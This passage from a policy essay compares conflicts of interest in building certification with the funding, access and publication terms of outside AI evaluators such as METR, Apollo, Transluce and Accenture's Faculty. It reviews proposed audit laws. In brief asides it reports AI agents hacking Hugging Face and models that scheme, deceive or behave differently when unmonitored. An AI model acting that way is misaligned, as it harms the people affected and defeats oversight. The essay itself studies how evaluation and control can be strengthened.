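The Australian state of New South Wales opened building certification to private firms in 1998. The law stops a builder from appointing the certifier unless the builder also owns the land. This protects a family that hires a company to build its house, but it does not protect future buyers of flats, because the developer usually owns the land until the flats are sold and can therefore appoint the certifier.

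In 2018, a national review by Peter Shergold and Bronwyn Weir called for stricter controls on certifiers' conflicts of interest but did not recommend ending private certification. The same year, the state government consulted on taking the choice of certifier away from developers, for example by assigning the next available certifier from a list. On Christmas Eve, residents had to leave Opal Tower, a new block of flats in Sydney, after cracks appeared in its concrete. Residents of another block, Mascot Towers, left the following June.

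The government did not adopt general assignment. A new law for certifiers, in force since July 2020, tightened the rules on conflicts and increased the penalties but still let owners choose their certifier. Assignment would have had practical drawbacks. A certifier who knows small houses may be a poor choice for a 30-storey tower, and the next person on the list may be busy or several hours away. A list limited to qualified people nearby would solve this in Sydney but might contain only two or three names in a country town.

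Instead, the state added its own check. Since September 2020, government inspectors have been able to enter apartment buildings under construction and block the certificate that allows people to move in. A certifier who overlooks a serious defect is now more likely to be exposed before the sale. The state did not change the other risk in the incentive condition, that of losing the client.

Surveys of apartment buildings provide some evidence of how often serious defects occur, which inquiries can't. Strata managers, who look after the shared parts of these buildings, reported serious defects in 39% of recent buildings in a 2021 survey for the government and in 53% in a follow-up two years later. The rise doesn't show that inspections failed, because many of the buildings were older than the new powers and owners had begun to look harder for defects. The surveys also count builders' mistakes,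 many of which a certifier who visits a site only at set stages could miss without favouring anybody.

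## How AI evaluators are funded and controlled

AI developers choose their own outside evaluators and negotiate separate terms with each one. AI evaluation does not yet have fixed fees, like those of German checking engineers, or random assignment, like that used in Gujarat. Until recently, most evaluators worked outside the company and tested finished or nearly finished models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked the software company Hugging Face, and pressure grew to give outsiders more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" the same day.

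An embedded assessment of this kind needs rules about who comes in, what they may see and what they may say afterwards. Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump has called "morally binding". According to Reuters, the one-page accord lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't say how the reviews should work. The companies and their evaluators have had to settle the terms between themselves.

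### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, to test its models and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justifies this by the urgency of the task. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

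The fee may not matter much to Accenture as a whole. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, which neither company has said it will, the $200 million a year would be roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. That is far below other professions' thresholds of 10% or 15%. Faculty is a much smaller business, and losing the contract would affect its managers more directly.

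Accenture has a larger interest in Anthropic's success through its other business. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies would form a joint business group built around its model, Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Some of them install Claude in clients' systems, so Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt the model that Faculty evaluates. TechInformed reported that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would also use Claude Code, a programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment.

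At Brumadinho, the danger was that the mine's owner would take its contracts elsewhere. Accenture could lose money even if Anthropic took criticism well, because clients might cancel Claude projects after reading that the model was unsafe. But Accenture also has reasons to want the truth, since it uses Claude in its own work and would have to answer to its clients if it had recommended a dangerous tool. It would also be costly for Anthropic to punish one of its biggest customers for a critical report.

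Faculty's independence depends largely on whether its testers answer to people who sell Claude projects. TÜV SÜD claimed a similar separation, but its emails suggested that it did not have one. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter that would rule out evaluators with other significant business with a developer.

Anthropic also decides whether the work continues. The agreement is not exclusive, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Accenture can therefore work for other developers, which would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic. But Anthropic can also bring in other evaluators, and Faculty would then be easier to replace.

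Embedded evaluators are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's, including conversations with staff and a view of models during training. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it was still working out exactly what the evaluators would see and how they would report it. Those details will probably be a better guide to Faculty's independence than the size of the budget.

### METR's donors and its free access

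METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It relies on donations, including about $17 million received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists. METR is in talks to do some embedded evaluation at Anthropic with its own money.

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have provided access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. The tokens are a payment in kind that a donor could replace, but METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, because only they can grant it.

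METR's policy removes the fee as a source of influence, but a developer still decides whether to invite METR, what to show it and whether to invite it again. An unpaid evaluator that has built its reputation on access to these companies has a lot to lose if they end that access.

Critics argue that donations also create conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, given its links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR's policy of refusing money from AI companies and their executives addresses the most obvious worry but doesn't exclude every investor or employee. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic would lose money if a METR report delayed an Anthropic model, and might gain if a report delayed an OpenAI model.

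Personal ties could matter as much as money. Few people know how to test AI models, and evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group. An evaluator may be checking a friend's work, or may hope to work for the developer later. Refusing the developer's money doesn't remove these conflicts, and a rule against hiring anyone with such ties would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

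Donors can also bias evaluators towards harshness. A donor who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more willing to give again after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. Still, a donor with no stake in the developer seems a safer source of money than the developer itself, because the donor gains nothing from a model's release and doesn't control the evidence.

### The dispute over publication

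In September, Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately been asking for much more control. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

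Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate description of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

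The two companies' replies are compatible with much of what the unnamed people said, since negotiating positions can change within days. In its reply, Anthropic also confirms that it wants the right to approve some reports. This would apply to new firms, which are the least able to resist because they have no track record and need a second engagement to build one. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, it could both pay for Faculty's reports and decide whether they are published.

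The companies have a real reason to want some control, because an evaluator who has watched a model in training could carry valuable methods to a rival. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If an evaluator finds that a training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes, the developer may have good commercial reasons to keep the method secret. Readers of a report that leaves it out would then have to take the conclusion on trust. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

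Some of the proposed protections would affect the evaluators' independence too. The companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch embedded teams, which might make other employees less willing to talk to the evaluators. They also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations rather than just individuals, a small specialist evaluator could depend on a single developer for months.

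Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly require this of the firms they work with. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, argued that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

#### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

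In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded it, but under their contract Epoch could not disclose this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know of OpenAI's role.

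After critics raised the matter in January 2025, Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch was also keeping a separate set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

Until the late disclosure, people reading about the benchmark couldn't ask what its funder had seen or make allowance for it. The delay doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems or that o3's score was wrong. Anthropic's announcement about Accenture was better on disclosure because it named the payer at the start.

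### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees willing to explain what the documents mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined the incident with Redwood Research, another non-profit.

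OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said its own investigation had confirmed the violations. It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

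The researchers called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals signalled to everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next.

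These statements don't show who is right. A company can have a sound rule about confidential information and enforce it against people it finds inconvenient, and employees can break such a rule for reasons they think are good. The effect on evaluators may be similar in either case, because an engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, will probably be careful about what to tell the next evaluator.

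The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter to its safety leadership. It signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

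On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to |
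| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's monitoring of its models | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

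(In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.)

#### Money and future work

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a place to work. METR's policy also rules out payment. OpenAI has agreed to supply the tools and computing needed for Apollo's tests.

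The prospect of more work is still a possible conflict of interest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't agreed on the details. The pilot runs from early December to about mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the next assessment. Even an unpaid evaluator can want that assessment badly, because it expects to learn far more from it.

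Goodfire's position is different because it studies what happens inside a model as it works, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But if OpenAI might make another offer, Goodfire's owners could gain far more from a sale than from any assessment fee.

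Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint research with OpenAI that tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control. This conflict is milder than TÜV SÜD's at Brumadinho, because Apollo's earlier work was itself a kind of test. Still, if those methods turned out to fail, Apollo might have to explain why it hadn't found the problem earlier.

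#### People and evidence

OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Few companies would give outsiders access to their most sensitive systems without such a check, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a researcher who had criticised the company. A published list of reasons for refusing people would make such an exclusion harder.

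Apollo is sending six people for four months, or about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says its assessors can use some of the same material as its own researchers, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models.

Evaluators still have far less access than employees, as Transluce says of its own pilot. It will see "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, along with their unedited reasoning and a selection of internal tests. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

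Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but METR's terms support part of the magazine's criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said it would ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

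Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports these criticisms and OpenAI's reply that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them as it learned what works.

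The rule on unapproved employees matters most when an employee wants to report a problem. An engineer is unlikely to tell Apollo that colleagues skipped a test if the company is listening. Korbak, who had been METR's contact before OpenAI dismissed him, wrote that embedded auditing would work only with employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

By early December, the limits on Apollo's access had drawn further criticism. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be honest, but it would also spare OpenAI a clear adverse finding. An owner in a construction dispute benefits similarly when missing records prevent a contractor from proving a claim.

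#### Redaction and attestation

Apollo and Transluce will write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, which in Apollo's case can include the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. In September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if publication would help attackers, but it also lets a company announce the fix together with the problem.

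Attestation, a newer idea, is OpenAI's formal confirmation of something Apollo learned from talking to employees. Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a warning system was switched off for two days during training. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

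The rule has some merit, because engineers can misremember things and a formal statement, unlike an informal conversation, puts the company on record. But it lets the payer decide whether some facts reach the public. The right to report a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI, especially if refusals become frequent. That pressure is weaker if readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and can't tell whether it was trivial or alarming.

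Transluce accepted a stricter limit in one respect. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released models. Transluce therefore can't share some of the most valuable evidence that embedding makes available. If it found that an internal model deceived its users, it could tell OpenAI but couldn't publish the finding.

The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee after raising them with its contact and then with executives, or directly if that fails. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, and it may well overrule managers. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, whereas a FIDIC dispute board is separate from both parties.

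Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to let these groups in, but says they don't meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the accord but not that promise. Mowshowitz seems right on both points. Assessors who can publicly describe their restrictions are in a better position than the evaluators whose contracts once hid the client's name, but OpenAI still decides much of what the assessors can see.

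### How evaluators have behaved

No study has measured whether paid AI evaluators are more lenient than unpaid ones. A good test would have both kinds examine the same model with the same access, but there are few evaluators of either kind. Two of METR's reviews offer some evidence about how an unpaid evaluator behaves when it depends on a developer for access.

The first concerned Anthropic, which argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that section of the report, using some non-public material. In May, it published its finding that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

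Much of Anthropic's argument relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing of the questions could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate it completely, which might be dangerous too.

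METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

This disagreement is more useful than a pass or fail because it separates the quality of the argument from the truth of the conclusion. METR also published two versions of its review, so readers can see what Anthropic's response changed. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR advised readers to use the first. A reviewer who wanted to protect the client would more likely have published only the second.

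The review is limited evidence against the suspicion that METR protects Anthropic. METR's criticism embarrassed the company but did not threaten a release, since Opus 4.6 was already in use and METR accepted that it was safe enough in this respect. A harder test would be whether METR would report a finding that kept a profitable model off the market for three months. Some visible criticism also helps METR maintain its reputation for independence, as the models of unsolicited credit ratings would predict.

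After the Hugging Face hack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

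But the evaluators also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. No fee was involved. Their account is more direct evidence of how the prospect of future access affected their work than anything outsiders could infer from the terms of a contract.

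METR and Redwood's reasoning wasn't necessarily selfish. If a blunt report leads every developer to refuse outside evaluators access after the next incident, the public learns less, and even an evaluator with no interest in its own future might soften a sentence to prevent this. The developer still benefits from the softer sentence. METR and Redwood may be right that their main conclusions were unchanged, but in Moore and colleagues' experiments people badly underestimated how much they had favoured a client. Many readers of a technical report also mainly remember its emphasis and tone.

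The investigation also had more ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site, and they ended up with six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. If they had accepted the original two days and the first set of transcripts, even an unbiased report could have missed much of what happened.

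## Remedies for AI evaluators compared with the evidence

The new American laws on AI audits restrict how developers may pay their reviewers but let developers choose who reviews them. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest by requiring each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check that the developer follows the state's safety rules. California and New York have similar safety rules but do not require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

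California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. It gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), but nobody has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An early version would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final text, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, CIO Dive reports.

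The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own published safety framework. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether their safety measures are good enough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee. The bill would override state audit laws such as the one in Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors.

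The European Union already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Article 37 is the only one of these texts that limits how long an auditor may serve, though it was not written for AI developers. The platform itself must verify its auditor's ability and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

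| Law or bill | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Limit on fees | Limit on tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No pay tied to results | None |
| California SB 813 | Whoever wants a review | Can be the company under review | Reasonable market rates, no pay tied to results | None |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No pay tied to results | None |
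| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | No pay tied to results | 10 years in a row |

All of these texts leave the choice of reviewer to the company, although the Gujarat trial and the Chilean vehicle tests suggest that who chooses matters a great deal.

### Fees that do not depend on the result

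A ban on paying by result imposes almost no burden and prevents the crudest bargain, payment in exchange for a favorable finding. But it may change little, since OpenAI already says it never pays its assessors this way, and the hope of another contract can still influence an evaluator on a flat fee.

California's phrase "reasonable market rates" makes it harder to disguise a reward as a generous fee, but it doesn't stop evaluators from underbidding each other. None of the laws sets a tariff like the one for German checking engineers. A tariff would protect the time available for testing, but somebody would have to keep it up to date. If it allowed $2 million for 60 days of work and a new kind of agent took 100 days to test, evaluators would have to lose money or skip tests. An AI evaluation is also harder to price than the audits in Gujarat, where the researchers could add up the samples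 and laboratory tests, because nobody knows in advance how many strange results will need a closer look.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose paying the evaluator in instalments for finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment. To earn them, the evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow a plan approved in advance. It would get nothing extra for finding more failures, so the payment wouldn't encourage harshness either.

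Milestones should work well to prevent skipped tests, which explained some of the false readings in Gujarat. They would do less to reduce sincere bias, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients even when paid a fixed fee. Milestones could also make evaluators less flexible. Suppose an evaluator notices partway through that a model behaves oddly when its inputs suggest it is not being monitored. The evaluator would have to document and justify any change to the plan, and might find it easier to continue as agreed.

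### Firewalls

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed public report at least once a quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control. The developer would see each report before publication and would have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would then tell readers whether the removals affect the conclusions.

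These terms would weaken the developer's control over publication, but they can't stop evaluators from softening a report themselves, as METR and Redwood's account of their work at OpenAI suggests. The FRONTIER Act adds a useful safeguard: the IVO must send its finished report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could still argue with the IVO during drafting, but it couldn't hold back the finished report. Under Illinois's Act, the auditor reports to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The state authorities also get a redacted copy.

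Another kind of firewall limits the other business an evaluator can do with the company it evaluates. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to these companies, much as US law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. The EU rule excludes auditors that have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and requires auditors to promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. The AI researchers' open letter of September 2026 is broader, because it covers any other significant business with the developer.

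Accenture's staff install Claude for Accenture's own clients, not as a service to Anthropic, so a ban on selling services to the developer might not cover this work. The open letter's rule probably would. Illinois forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest". The phrase must mean something narrower than receiving a fee, since the Act allows fees. If it means only ownership, a joint sales business would be legal.

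Banning evaluators from doing other business with the developer looks safer than a barrier inside the firm. TÜV SÜD's separate departments knew what the company stood to lose, and Boeing's managers could still use pay and layoffs against employees protected by federal law. A ban removes one reason to please the developer, but evaluators would still want another contract. Chile's test stations had no other business at all and still became more lenient when drivers could choose between stations.

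The ban would also exclude some of the largest firms from an understaffed field, leaving the work to specialists that might earn most of their income from three or four developers. Mathis and colleagues' model suggests that income from elsewhere can keep a reviewer honest, so the ban should cover only business that depends on the developer under review. A large engineering firm that earns its income from bridges could then evaluate AI models, if it could hire people with the expertise.

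### Rotation with few evaluators

The EU's ten-year limit would hardly affect AI evaluation now, because most specialist evaluators have existed for less than ten years. A shorter limit would matter more, but the evidence for one is weak. The quality of US audits declined little, if at all, over a partner's five-year term, and new audit firms needed many extra hours to learn about the client. A new AI evaluator would likewise have to learn a developer's training systems and monitoring tools, which change quickly.

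Rotation may do little if the developer picks the next evaluator, as Gujarat's plants picked their next auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee rotate the work among qualified IVOs or choose between them competitively. Removing the developer's say in the choice would probably help more than the rotation itself.

Charnock and colleagues also mention cooling-off periods, but as a way to protect trade secrets. An evaluator that has watched one developer train a model might have to wait before working for a rival. The wait could make the evaluator more dependent on its current client, because it couldn't quickly replace a lost contract.

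The wait could also leave some developers without anyone to hire. Suppose six organisations are qualified and four developers each need one. Every evaluator must leave after four years and wait a year before working for a rival. If all four terms end together, only two evaluators are free for four places. Staggering the terms so that one ends each year would leave two candidates for each vacancy, because the evaluator that left the year before would have finished waiting.

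Replacing a few evaluators at a time would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole organisation. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, which requires evaluators who remember what the developer did six months ago. A team of six could replace two members a year and keep that knowledge, much as the firms with staggered audit partners did. This would help limit stale habits and friendships with the developer's staff, but the evaluation organisation would still want to keep the developer as a client.

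### Disclosure and recusal

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that test AI models, publishes a standard called AEF-1. Kalkar and colleagues adopt its rule that people don't evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. The audit proposals that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 ban such stakes only for lead auditors, so other members of the audit team could still own shares in the company.

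Losing those three could hurt the evaluation if they understand the model best. Selling the shares would solve some cases, but not if the company is private and restricts sales. Recusal is still one of the easier remedies to enforce, because anyone with the records can tell whether a person owns shares.

The laws rely more on disclosure. Illinois requires each audit report to name the people involved and any conflicts they have. California requires an IVO to report every year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's lead partner would sign a statement that the IVO has no conflicts, as later regulations define them.

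When a conflict is disclosed only in the published report, readers may be able to do nothing except trust the report less, and they have to guess by how much. For example, Brundage's institute, AVERI, campaigns for AI audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of AI developers. An insurer might profit if audits became common, and an employee might want the employer to look safe or might know about dangers that outsiders don't. Readers can't learn from a list of donors which of these possibilities matters. Disclosure would be more useful if evaluators made it before starting work, to someone who could appoint a different evaluator.

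Shared opinions are harder to deal with than stock ownership. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often know each other and think alike about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". A recusal rule broad enough to prevent this would leave very few people to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest further research, and teams with a wider range of skills.

### A second evaluator

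Gujarat's back-checkers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. None of the American laws or bills requires such regular retesting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could order another assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. Kalkar and colleagues would keep a protected reserve to pay for retests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto. But they would release the money only in response to evidence or risks set out in advance, so a softened report that raises no suspicion might never trigger a retest. Kalkar and colleagues also want random reviews of IVOs' work, but reviewing a file doesn't repeat the test.

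The FRONTIER Act would make exposure much more costly. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the safety standard, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. In the earlier example of an evaluator with four equally valuable clients, an honest adverse report made a client 25 percentage points more likely to leave. If exposure costs the evaluator a fifth of its business, honesty pays only when the chance of exposure is at least about 31%. If exposure costs it the whole business, a 6.25% chance is enough, which occasional random retests could achieve.

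The threat to revoke a licence may be less believable if only five IVOs hold one, because the clients of an IVO that lost its licence would have to find a replacement among the other four. Revocation could also punish an evaluator for an honest mistake, so some good organisations might decide not to apply.

Who chooses the second evaluator matters as much as the retest. The bill lets the Under Secretary order the developer to "obtain" another assessment but doesn't say who chooses the evaluator. If the developer chooses, the second evaluator has the same conflict of interest as the first.

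Some judgments in AI evaluation, such as whether to count a success that came from a shortcut, can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as emissions from a boiler chimney can. But a second team could rescore the same records without knowing the first team's answers. If the first team accepts 90 of 100 successes and the second accepts 70, readers know that at least 20 depend on judgment, even if nobody can say which team is right. Rescoring would cost much less than running the model again, and it could reveal a consistent bias towards the client. The developer would have to keep the confidential records intact and let more outsiders see them.

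### Settling disputes over access and redactions

AEF-1 also sets minimum conditions for the evidence and resources an evaluator needs, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The evaluator should at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally should see the model's internal workings. It should also have enough computing power to try new tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over its methods and how it presents its results. Charnock and colleagues note that the Forum later endorsed embedded assessments and set conditions for those too.

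Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that people who designed tests without controlling the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. The study's definition of independence includes freedom from the supplier, so this finding is partly true by definition. The finding still fits METR fairly well, since METR chooses its own methods but needs developers to provide the models.

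A standard helps only if someone can enforce it. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority for disputes about access. The evaluator would put its request and reasons in writing, and the company could object and suggest an alternative, such as a summary of the requested logs. If they couldn't agree, the authority would make a final and binding decision. Disputes about the findings would go to a panel of other IVOs. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

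The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a legal right to the access they reasonably need, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses. The Under Secretary could also read an unredacted report and decide within 30 days whether a redaction removed too much. But only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could request that review, so an IVO that objected to a redaction would have to persuade one of them to request it.

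On a building site, either party can take a dispute to the board without asking an official first, and the board has 84 days to decide. That would be too slow for AI, because Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so the decision could arrive after the next model is out. For a standing body that knew the developer's systems, a reasonable limit would be one week to decide a dispute over a document and two weeks for one over a redaction.

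Contractors also have money to gain from a challenge, but they still let small errors go. An evaluator would gain only a better report, and it might annoy a developer whose business it needs next year. The rules could solve this by automatically sending the authority every refusal that lasts more than a few days, so the evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether to complain.

Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to the government. Such a committee can act quickly and already has access to secrets. But unlike a dispute board, it belongs to one of the parties. An outside authority would need the same technical knowledge and security checks, and would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

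### A pooled fund with an assignment committee

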